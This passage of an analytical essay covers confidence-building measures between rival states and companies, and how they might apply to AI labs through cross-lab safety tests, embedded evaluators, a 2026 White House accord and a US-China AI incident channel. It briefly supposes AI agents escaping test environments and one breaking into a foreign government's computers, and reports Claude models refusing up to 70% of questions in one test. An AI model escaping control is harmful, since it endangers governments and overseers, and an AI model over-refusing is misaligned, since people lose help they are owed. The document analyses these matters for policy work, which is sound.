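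The record of particular complaints is better evidence. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the rules six times in eight days around the *Harlan County*, which was watching an exercise in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's review. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, recounts that a Pentagon lawyer argued that the review was the place to complain, and the American delegation went to Moscow on time. The Americans turned down the more lavish entertainment, and their hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

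In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and Soviet ships then harassed the American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage. The United States protested under the agreement. "Cut it out," the American Pacific Fleet commander recalled telling the Soviets, "and they did" (Naval Historical Foundation, *Trust Began with a Lie*, 2016). Lehman said in 1983 that other kinds of Soviet harassment had stopped after the Americans raised them at a review, and that the US Navy had changed how its aircraft approached Soviet bombers after a Soviet complaint. Both men were American officials praising their own country's agreement, but Lehman was sceptical of arms control and had little reason to flatter Moscow.

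Zhang is more sceptical in *Beyond Competition*, arguing that both governments wanted to reduce incidents in ways that suited their other plans, and that the agreement changed the form of their confrontation without easing the tension. That may be true, but having fewer collisions is worthwhile even if the navies remain enemies. The protection has weakened since then. In April 2016 two Russian attack aircraft made repeated low passes over the American destroyer *Donald Cook* in the Baltic, and in November 2017 a Russian fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol plane. Anthony, Su and Saalman (2023) say in *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* that it is unclear how well today's arrangements would cope with incidents at sea.

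### Announcing military exercises

A large exercise looks much like preparation for an invasion, and an invasion can begin as an exercise. European states, the United States and Canada agreed on three increasingly strict sets of rules to help tell them apart:

| Agreement | Advance notice | Foreign observers | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki, 1975 | 21 days, for more than 25,000 troops | Voluntary | None |
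| Stockholm, 1986 | 42 days, from 13,000 troops | Compulsory from 17,000 | Inspections that the host could not refuse |
| Vienna Document, 2011 version | 42 days, from 9,000 troops | Compulsory from 13,000 | Inspections and a yearly exchange of data on forces |

The Helsinki rules did little to reassure states. In September 1981, the Soviet Union announced a huge exercise near Poland, which was in turmoil, but didn't say how many troops would take part. The rules also covered only troops in the field, so they missed some of the most alarming activity, such as Able Archer 83, a NATO rehearsal of nuclear release that mainly involved headquarters. *Is security still the chiefest enemy* (2024) concludes that exercises remained a point of conflict in Cold War Europe despite the measures.

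Compulsory inspection was a bigger change. In August 1987 American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk, which no Soviet government would have allowed a few years earlier. Such inspections were routine for about two decades.

Russia then found ways round the rules. It divided large exercises into smaller ones under separate commands, and it held "snap" exercises, which are exempt from advance notice because the troops themselves get none. NATO (2017) compared the numbers Russia announced with outside estimates:

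| Exercise | Region | Troops announced | Troops estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zapad 2013 | West | 11,920 | 90,000 |
| Vostok 2014 | East | 100,000 | 155,000 |
| Kavkaz 2016 | South | 12,500 | 120,000 |
| Zapad 2017 | West | 12,700 | 60,000–70,000 |

NATO is Russia's opponent, and its estimates are uncertain and add together activities that Russia counted separately. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Zapad 2017 vs Zapad 2021* puts the 2017 exercise at 100,000 troops. But Russia's announced figures are suspicious even without the estimates. Russia kept announcing numbers just below the 13,000 troops that would have obliged it to invite observers in the west and south, where the Vienna rules apply, but freely announced 100,000 in the east, where they don't. In 2008 it held an exercise on Georgia's border and invaded Georgia within a week of the exercise's end. A Russian general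 said the figures for that exercise were "officially underestimated" to avoid having to invite observers.

Joint exercises in Belarus in early 2022 involved nearly 30,000 Russian troops and hid preparations for the invasion of Ukraine, according to Arms Control Today's *Belarus, Russia Practice Nuclear Operations*. Ukraine used the Vienna Document to ask Russia for an explanation and got no answer. Russia has since stopped applying the document.

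The European Leadership Network's *Not so quiet on the Western Front* (2025) argues that governments should treat such evasion as a sign of what a rival intends. This is sensible, since a country that is only training its army loses little by letting observers watch. But Russia also dodged the rules in 2016 and 2017 without starting a new war, so although evasion justified suspicion, it did not reliably predict when an attack would come.

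Belarus still uses the rules that its ally Russia abandoned. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia and Belarus Decrease Parameters of Zapad 2025 Joint Military Exercise* reports that Belarus announced a cut of almost half from the planned 13,000 troops, moved parts of the exercise away from NATO's borders and still planned to invite observers, although an exercise of the new size did not require them. Russia was short of troops because of the war in Ukraine, so the gesture may have involved little sacrifice. Other governments also had reason to doubt any assurance from Belarus, which had served as a base for the invasion.

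### Nuclear neighbours

Argentina and Brazil each built a uranium enrichment plant outside international inspection, and each could suspect the other of wanting a bomb. There were some grounds for suspecting Brazil, whose military had dug a deep shaft, apparently for a nuclear test. President Fernando Collor publicly closed the shaft in September 1990.

Argentina and Brazil set up a joint inspectorate, ABACC, in 1991. Each country must declare all its nuclear material, and each country's inspectors check the other's plants. They carry out roughly a hundred inspections a year, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected alongside them since 1994. Neither country has built a bomb, and ABACC has never reported that either diverted material to one.

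The inspectorate came at the end of a long reconciliation. The two governments had settled a dispute over dams on the Paraná river in 1979, Brazil had helped Argentina diplomatically during the Falklands War, and by 1985 both countries had civilian presidents. In 1987 and 1988 the presidents visited each other's enrichment plants. By 1991 the two governments already largely trusted each other, so the inspectors confirmed that trust more than they corrected a misperception. They were also useful because they made it harder for a later government to break that trust secretly.

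In the mid-1980s Pakistan feared that India would bomb its enrichment plant at Kahuta, as Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. In December 1988 the two countries agreed not to attack each other's nuclear sites and to exchange lists of them every 1 January. Although they have never reconciled, they have exchanged lists every year from 1992 to 2026, including after the Kargil war of 1999, the mobilisation of 2002 and four days of fighting in May 2025.

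India and Pakistan each reportedly left an enrichment plant off their first lists, and nobody inspects the sites. The lists also cannot show whether either side is planning an attack. The exchange has probably survived partly because it requires so little of either country. Neither has attacked the other's listed sites, but both had other strong reasons not to, since an attack could spread radioactive material and invite retaliation in kind. During the fighting in 2025, India denied rumours that it had struck a suspected nuclear store in Pakistan's Kirana Hills. The agreement may have made that denial easier to believe because it made such a strike plainly illegitimate, though there is no evidence that it did.

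### Forms that nobody checked

The members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed in 1986 to report every year on their high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. They later added vaccine plants and past weapons programmes. The reports were meant to stop governments from mistaking defensive research for a weapons programme. For about thirty years, fewer than half of the members reported in a typical year. The share has passed half only recently, and many reports are incomplete or closed to the public.

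Even a full set of reports would have given little reassurance, because no one verifies them. The Soviet Union submitted reports from 1987 while hiding its weapons programme. Russia admitted in its 1992 report that the programme had existed, which was valuable, but its existence was already known by then. A missing report is also weak evidence of wrongdoing, because a government that wants to deceive its rivals will file one, while an innocent government with a small health ministry may not.

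### The end of Open Skies for its largest members

The Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992 and in force from 2002, let its members fly unarmed aircraft with cameras over all of one another's territory at short notice. Members flew more than 1,500 missions and had to share the pictures with any other member that wanted them. The flights made it harder to prepare a surprise attack and easier to disprove a false alarm about one.

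The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020, complaining that Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad, the Russian territory on the Baltic, and kept them away from part of the Georgian border. Russia left in December 2021, saying it had no assurance that America's allies would keep the pictures from their flights from Washington. The other members, including Belarus, still belong.

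Both complaints had some basis, but neither country needed the flights much. The United States had spy satellites that could capture more detail than the treaty's cameras were allowed to, and Russia had satellites of its own. The flights were most valuable to smaller members without satellites, but they could not stop the United States and Russia, the treaty's two most important parties, from leaving.

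### Calls that China did not answer

The United States and China agreed in 1998 to set up a hotline between their leaders, and later added one between their defence ministries. Also in 1998, they signed a maritime consultation agreement that, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, borrowed many provisions from the US-Soviet naval agreement, including yearly meetings whose details are kept private.

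These channels have repeatedly failed when the United States most wanted them. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, killing the Chinese pilot, senior Chinese officials did not take the American ambassador's calls for several hours. Kurt Campbell, then President Biden's adviser on Asia, said in 2021 that the few times Americans had used a hotline to China, it rang in an empty room for hours. China cancelled several rounds of military talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

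Chinese officers may have been silent because they were waiting for instructions from the Communist Party leadership. But there was also a dispute that a hotline could not resolve. Each side understood what the other was doing, but they disagreed about whether the Americans had a right to conduct surveillance near China's coast. China regards the surveillance as hostile and illegal, and it harasses the ships and planes to raise "the costs and risks of these operations", according to a paper from the National Defense University. If the harassment works because it is dangerous, a hotline that makes encounters safer also makes the harassment less effective. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky intercepts of American aircraft by Chinese ones in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the decade before.

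### Whether better relations deserve the credit

Rivals may sign agreements like these only when they are already becoming friendlier. Incidents would then have fallen anyway, and the agreement would be a by-product of the thaw. The dates give this objection a good deal of support:

| Measure | Relations when it was agreed | What happened when relations were bad |
|---|---|---|
| Moscow-Washington hotline | Just after their worst crisis | Both sides kept it, and sometimes used it for threats |
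| Incidents at Sea | Détente, after several dangerous collisions | Yearly reviews continued, and some harassment stopped after protests |
| Exercise rules | Détente in 1975, the Gorbachev thaw from 1986 | Russia evaded them, then stopped applying them |
| Argentine-Brazilian inspectorate | After years of reconciliation | Relations have never been bad enough to test it |
| Indian-Pakistani lists | A brief improvement after a war scare in 1987 | The exchange never missed a year |
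| Open Skies | The end of the Cold War | The two largest members left |

The United States proposed talks on naval incidents in March 1968, but the Soviet Union did not agree until November 1970, and the two countries signed an agreement at the summit that marked the high point of détente. Ling (2012), in *Confidence-building measures*, analysed a large set of such agreements and identified several factors that made rivals more likely to sign one. Rivals that sign therefore differ from those that do not, so comparing how peaceful the two groups are afterwards would give a misleading picture of how well the agreements worked.

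A thaw can explain why governments sign an agreement, but not what they do under it after the thaw ends. Lehman's count of 40 serious naval incidents a year, down from 100, comes from 1982 and 1983, when relations were about as bad as they had been in the late 1960s or worse, so a thaw can hardly account for the drop. The end of the Vietnam War might, because it removed one of the places where the two fleets had met most often. The harassment that stopped after a protest in September 1983 is harder to attribute to other causes, because nothing else about relations was improving that month.

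An Air University review of Winkler's book goes further and says that the two navies cooperated partly because of the tension between their countries. The same was true of the hotline. Diplomats had suggested such a link in 1958 without success, and the two governments agreed on it only after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them both.

The exercise rules, however, fit the objection. They worked well while Russia and the West were on good terms and failed when Russia was preparing for war. Ling helps explain why, arguing that states keep promises to give notice only while they have more to lose from an accident than to gain from surprise. A government planning an invasion values surprise more than avoiding an accident.

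The best statistical evidence comes from agreements that end wars. In *Peace Time*, Fortna studied cease-fires between states and tested whether strong agreements, such as those with demilitarised zones, peacekeepers or joint commissions to settle disputes, lasted longer only because they followed wars after which peace was easier to keep. She found that states generally put more effort into an agreement when peace was harder to keep. Strong agreements still markedly reduced the risk of another war after she controlled for how decisive and destructive the war had been and for the two sides' relative strength. This is good evidence that strong cease-fires help keep the peace, but states that have just fought a war may want safeguards much more than rivals who have not.

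Bernauer and colleagues' dataset can't show by itself how well peacetime measures worked, because it scores each one from 1 to 5 on how effective it should be in theory and doesn't record results. The scoring assumes that a signal is harder to fake when it demands more of the state sending it. The treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe gets a 4 and the Incidents at Sea agreement gets a 3, yet Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2007, while reviews under the naval agreement were still going on ten years later. The dataset also leaves out most cases of states quitting an agreement, because its compilers assumed that this was rare. After the withdrawals from Open Skies, that assumption looks less safe than it did when the dataset was published in 2010.

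### Conditions for success

Chai gives seven reasons why the Incidents at Sea agreement succeeded, including its simplicity, the navies' shared culture and the lack of publicity. The reasons are plausible, but one case cannot show which of them mattered. Comparing the agreement with confidence-building measures that failed narrows them down somewhat.

There is fairly good evidence that agreements work better when they cover conduct the other side can see. Collisions and mock attacks at sea had witnesses, and the American and Soviet navies brought photographs, charts and logs to their reviews, so the guilty side usually admitted its fault. Outsiders could not see into Soviet biological laboratories, and the declaration forms were worthless there. Russia's military exercises fall in between, because outsiders could tell that they were large but could not prove how many troops were under one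 command. Visibility is not enough, however, since China's intercepts of American aircraft have continued even though they are as easy to film as the Soviet Navy's actions were.

Regular use seems to help a measure survive, but there is less evidence that it changes behaviour. The yearly naval review gave officers a reason to meet in 1980, when their governments were barely speaking, and someone would have had to defend cancelling it. India and Pakistan's exchange of lists has lasted for much the same reason, with no clear effect on anything else. Biological weapons reports are also due every year, but for decades most governments did not submit them.

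The case for leaving confidence-building to military officers is weaker than its popularity suggests, because officers can settle only what their governments are willing to settle. American and Soviet officers did find it easier than diplomats to discuss a dangerous maneuver without bringing up Afghanistan. But the maritime agreement with China also gave naval officers private yearly meetings, and it did not stop Chinese harassment.

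Of these explanations, mutual benefit has the most support. The American and Soviet navies both had expensive ships to lose, both wanted to sail wherever they liked, and either could punish the other by resuming the harassment. The United States and Russia left Open Skies when they thought they no longer needed it, and Russia gave up the exercise rules when it wanted to hide an invasion. This explanation is easy to misuse, because one can decide after a measure has failed that it can't have benefited both sides. It is more persuasive when someone identifies the missing benefit in advance. UNCLOS Debate's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* summarises one such argument, which advised Washington against making a Soviet-style agreement with China. According to that argument, the Soviet Union had wanted free seas as much as the United States did, but China and the United States had opposite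 views of who may sail where.

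## Confidence-building measures between companies, and their use in AI

Companies seldom let competitors inspect their operations, but American nuclear operators, airlines and banks have all accepted some form of shared or outside inspection. Their experience may be a better guide for AI labs than treaties between governments, because these firms, like AI labs, had investors to satisfy and competition law to obey.

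### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread their instruments but recovered in time. Eighteen months later the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The crew there had never heard about the Ohio incident, and the reactor partly melted down. By the end of 1979 U.S. nuclear utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants and share lessons from incidents like these.

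About every two years, staff from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and engineers on loan from other utilities spend roughly two weeks at a plant, watching crews work and questioning them. They grade the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The grades are not public, but according to Joseph Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, INPO's president showed them to the assembled chief executives once a year. The head of a badly run company had to sit among his peers while they looked at his result.

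The utilities took part mainly because another accident at any plant might have turned the public against all of them, which is why Rees's book is titled *Hostages of Each Other*. Their shared insurer also charged less for plants with good grades. And the utilities gave up very little, since each sold electricity in its own territory at a regulated price and could not use what it learned to take a neighbour's customers. AI labs have the same reason to fear each other's accidents, but an engineer from Birch who spent two weeks inside Alder would learn very valuable secrets.

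Embarrassment in front of other executives was not always enough without a regulator that could close a plant. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote to the owner's directors blaming the company's management, and its two top executives soon left.

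American reactors became much more reliable under this system. They produced less than 60% of their possible output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s, and emergency shutdowns became rare. INPO probably deserves a good part of the credit. But the regulator also became stricter after the accident, and in the late 1990s better operators bought many of the weaker plants. The inspections could miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure.

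### Airlines' pooled safety reports

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks before. United had warned its own pilots, but it had no routine way to warn TWA's.

Since 1976 pilots have been able to report their own errors to NASA, which removes names before sharing the reports. The aviation regulator waives penalties for most unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. Airlines have also pooled flight data and crew reports since 2007 in a system run by MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation. An airline can compare itself with the industry average but cannot look up a competitor's data.

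American passenger airlines then went almost sixteen years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a major fatal crash. Better aircraft and training also contributed, so nobody can say how much of this record is due to the shared reports. The run ended when an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found more than 15,000 occasions in just over three years when airliners and helicopters had come close to each other around that airport, in data the government already had but had not acted on.

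Airlines share this information because a crash frightens passengers away from flying in general, and pilots share it because they do not expect punishment. Both kinds of sharing depend on removing names, so the system is nearly useless for correcting suspicions about a particular rival. If AI labs copied it, Alder would learn that some lab's agents had escaped from a test environment and how to prevent that in its own tests, but not whether Birch was careless.

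### Examiners who work inside banks

Federal examiners work full-time inside the largest American banks, which must admit them by law. There is reasonable evidence that close supervision helps. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020) compared the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which supervisors watch most closely, with similar banks in districts that had larger ones. The closely watched banks held less risky loans and were no less profitable.

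On-site examiners can still miss serious problems. One federal agency had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when the bank's traders in London lost some $6 billion on derivatives. A Senate investigation found that the bank had withheld information about the trades from the agency, and that the agency had not followed up on the warning signs it did have. Examiners who spend years at one bank may also come to see things as the bank does.

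Bank examinations are meant to protect depositors and the financial system, not to reassure competitors. Rival banks learn almost nothing from them, because federal rules forbid a bank to reveal the grade its examiners give it, partly because a bad grade could start a run on the bank. An AI lab that wants to reassure its rivals would need inspectors who can publish their findings.

### When cooperation becomes a cartel

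Airlines have also shown how companies can misuse a shared database. In the late 1980s the big American airlines published their fares through a clearing house they jointly owned. An airline could post a higher fare that would start in two weeks, wait to see whether the others matched it, and withdraw it if they did not. The Justice Department sued in 1992, arguing that the airlines were fixing prices without meeting, and that this had cost passengers more than a billion dollars. The airlines settled and gave up the practice.

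If two AI labs told each other their release dates, one could use the other's date to avoid cutting its own tests short, or both could use the dates to avoid competing for customers. A court would see the same messages in either case, so it might not be able to tell which purpose the labs had.

An agreement that restricts competition can violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings. Companies can also use agreements to delay safety measures. American carmakers agreed in the 1950s to share their research on pollution controls, and in 1969 the Justice Department accused them of using the agreement to delay installing the equipment. The carmakers settled the case without admitting the charge.

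Nicholas Felstead (2025) argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust enforcement may deter labs from joint testing and information sharing even when these clearly help the public. Anthropic later raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause, and Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the law might prevent one. AI companies have since asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators also tried to add an exemption to the annual defence bill.

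AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption has met a lot of suspicion. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that want the exemption while also asking for more safety rules (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and propose a structure for safety talks until Washington offers better leadership.

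Hanley and Rao are right to be wary of a broad antitrust exemption. A law that let the leading labs agree on how fast to improve their products would also protect them from anyone trying to overtake them. Labs can already do a good deal without an exemption. Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. For example, companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan, and in 2014 the department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of information about cyberattacks was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

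The legal risk is real, so "a ruse" goes too far. In September 2026 a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow down, at the expense of paying subscribers (AP, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). By then their leaders had done little more than call publicly for restraint. The suit may fail, but plaintiffs who win an antitrust case collect three times their losses, so a lab's lawyers have good reason to keep its executives from discussing schedules with competitors. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still featured debate over whether an agreed slowdown would count as ordinary safety cooperation or need special protection.

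Companies probably need no new law, or only a narrow one, to run joint tests, report incidents and admit outside inspectors. But a binding agreement on the pace of development seems to need government approval, and the government could attach conditions, such as an end date and a seat for itself at the meetings.

### Six proposals from 2023

OpenAI and a security research group at the University of California, Berkeley, held a workshop on confidence-building measures for AI in January 2023. Sarah Shoker, Andrew Reddie and colleagues published the results that August in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*. The participants had governments in mind as well as labs, and proposed six kinds of measure:

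| Proposal | What a rival could learn | What a lab could leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotlines | How the other side explains an emergency | Whatever does not suit the explanation |
| Sharing reports of incidents | How a lab behaves after something goes wrong | Incidents that no outsider noticed |
| Model and system cards, which describe a model's tests and limits | Which dangers the lab tested for | Tests it skipped, and models it has not released |
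| Watermarks and records of where content came from | Whether a model made a picture or text | Anything about the lab's plans |
| Joint exercises, including attacks on a model to find its weaknesses | How the other side's staff think about danger | What its executives would decide |
| Sharing datasets and tests | How carefully a lab measures danger | Whether it acts on the results |

Most of these measures show more about how carefully a lab works than about what it intends to do. This is useful because lab leaders can misread how much a rival cares about safety. But only the hotline and the joint exercises would give evidence about what Birch would do if Alder held back, and neither would be conclusive.

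System cards have become the most routine of the six measures. They usually appear with a model or after it, too late to influence a rival who is deciding whether to hurry. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. Outsiders could not tell whether Google had finished the tests late or had only published the card late.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, agreed in 2025 to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities. They keep the exchanges private, so outsiders can't easily judge how much they tell each other.

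### Tests of each other's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results in late August. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company switched off some of its external safeguards so the other could see how the models themselves behaved.

Neither company's models did clearly better overall. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved as well as or better than its own models on most of its tests, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models refused far fewer but gave more wrong answers.

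The result for o3 would have corrected any Anthropic employee who assumed that all of OpenAI's models were less safe than Anthropic's. But the models were already on sale, so Anthropic could have run many of the same tests without permission. The exercise also had no bearing on how long either company would test its next model. OpenAI released GPT-5 before the results came out, and the tests did not cover it.

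By agreeing to the tests, each company let a competitor look for faults and publish them. This was at least a mild signal of good intentions, since a company with something terrible to hide would probably have refused. The cooperation also continued during a dispute. In early August, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, accusing it of breaking the terms of service, but said it would keep allowing access for safety evaluations. The American and Soviet navies similarly kept up their yearly reviews after the invasion of Afghanistan.

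The exercise also had some of the features that helped agreements between states. The models' behaviour was easy to observe, and each side got free criticism from experts. But it lacked regular use, and one summer's tests cannot show whether a lab would still open its models to a rival when a damaging result might spoil an important release.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Embedded evaluators come closest to what Alder would need in order to check on Birch. Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October 2026 in *An update on independent evaluators*, and OpenAI followed a month later with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

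| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six staff of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Like an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each |
| Power over what they publish | Can require narrow redactions, but has no veto | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Anthropic also works with other evaluators, who get less access and have weaker rights to publish.

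Anthropic compared the METR staff to resident bank examiners. METR's position is weaker in one respect, because it is there at Anthropic's invitation, whereas banks cannot throw their examiners out. Amodei wants legislation to require embedded evaluators, which would fix this. But unlike bank examiners, METR can tell the public what it finds, which is why the arrangement is useful to rivals.

An evaluator could confirm facts that a rival would otherwise have to take on trust. When a lab announces that it has delayed a training run, as Anthropic did in November, an evaluator with access to its systems can check whether the run has started. If the lab postpones a release for safety, the evaluator can check whether a finished model exists. Anthropic had no such evaluator in 2022, when it held back its chatbot and OpenAI heard only rumours.

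An evaluator is much less likely to learn what the chief executive would do if a competitor pulled ahead. The chief executive may not know, and can keep the most sensitive conversations off the company's systems. Six people also cannot watch everything in a large company, just as 65 examiners could not at JPMorgan.

The limits on publication may matter more than the number of evaluators. Suppose Alder and Birch promise each other ten weeks of testing before every release. Alder thinks it 60% likely that Birch will keep its promise, and will keep its own only if that probability is above two-thirds. An evaluator inside Birch publishes a clean report. If Birch had kept its promise, the evaluator would have published a clean report 95% of the time. If Birch had broken it, Alder would have heard about the breach 70% of the time. Alder's trust in Birch rises to

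(0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.3) ≈ 0.83

which is easily enough. The result gets worse if redactions and delays make Alder less likely to hear about a breach in time:

| Chance that Alder would hear of a breach in time | Alder's trust after a clean report |
|---|---|
| 70% | 83% |
| 35% | 69% |
| 20% | 64% |

In the last row, Alder would cut its tests short even though Birch had kept its word and an honest evaluator had confirmed it. A delay of a few months could do as much damage as a redaction, because Alder has to decide before the delay ends.

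METR now works inside both companies, somewhat like a shared inspector. It could apply the same standard to both, and each lab would know from its own experience how thorough METR is. But METR must not carry one lab's plans to the other. If the labs used METR to coordinate release dates, they could face the same accusation as the airlines that used a clearing house. News that a rival is very close can also make a lab hurry, so evaluators who want to slow the race should say more about a lab's safety practices than about how good its next model is.

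The design of these arrangements fits fairly well with the conditions under which confidence-building measures succeed between states. Outsiders can see conduct that is normally invisible, and the evaluators are there all the time rather than once a year. It is much less clear whether every major competitor benefits enough to join, since neither agreement covers Google, Meta or any Chinese developer. Both arrangements are only weeks old, so it is too early to judge the results. We will know more when an evaluator wants to publish something that the company badly wants to keep quiet.

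### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. They agreed that developers of frontier models should have four layers of control:

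- internal monitoring of what models can do and how they behave, in training and in use
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord created no legal duties, but Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks presented it as a success.

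Signing required almost no sacrifice, so a signature reveals almost nothing about a company's intentions. Amodei and Zuckerberg both signed, although they disagree about a joint slowdown. A promise that is only morally binding also depends on the people who made it, and Huang had resigned from Nvidia by the time Trump met China's leader in November (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

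The companies' next steps could be more informative. If xAI, which did not answer the Future of Life Institute's safety survey, now hires a demanding outside auditor and lets the auditor publish, its rivals will have reason to form a better opinion of it. The accord lets xAI keep much from them, because the auditor's reports go to a committee of the company's own board and the other signatories have no right to see them.

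The naval reviews suggest that the regular meetings are the most promising part of the accord, but the meetings carry a legal risk. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had propped up the price of petrol. The companies argued that federal officials had known and approved, but the Court held that informal government approval gave them no immunity. The White House's encouragement would therefore not protect AI companies whose discussions moved from standards to schedules. It is too early to tell whether the meetings will matter, and the companies could satisfy most of the accord by describing what they already do.

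### The channel between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held one round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, then dropped the subject. Trump and Xi Jinping revived it at their Beijing summit in May 2026. In September, negotiators discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, despite deep mistrust on both sides (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). Later that month, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents and a regular dialogue, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

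China's government calls its talks with the United States an AI dialogue, while the White House calls them a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China announced that the next round would take place in November (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026), and the White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

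It is unclear whether that round took place. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI during an hour-long meeting in Shenzhen two days later, but by early December there was no public report that the dialogue had met. The Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes Xi's call for more coordination on AI safety but does not mention the dialogue or the channel.

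Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the Chinese account, Xi said only that AI should always remain under human control. Even if both presidents meant what Bessent described, neither government could easily check whether the other was complying, because an autonomous weapon can look exactly like one that waits for a human order.

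The incident channel has a clearer purpose. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes Bessent as saying the dialogue is meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". If an AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a foreign government's computers, it would look like a deliberate attack, and both countries would gain from a quick explanation. The Moscow-Washington hotline began with a similar fear of accidents.

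An explanation is less convincing if the other side cannot check it. The Soviets could use their ships to check what President Johnson said over the hotline in 1967, but Beijing would have no comparable way to confirm that a runaway model caused a break-in, and a government that really had attacked could claim the same thing. A credible warning would have to include technical evidence, such as the model's logs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

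The governments have not published who will staff the channel, what counts as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert. Christopher LaRoche, cited in EconoTimes, warns that without shared criteria one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack. If Beijing never sends an alert, the lack of a reporting threshold also means Washington cannot tell whether Chinese developers have had no serious incidents or have had several that Beijing thought too small to mention.

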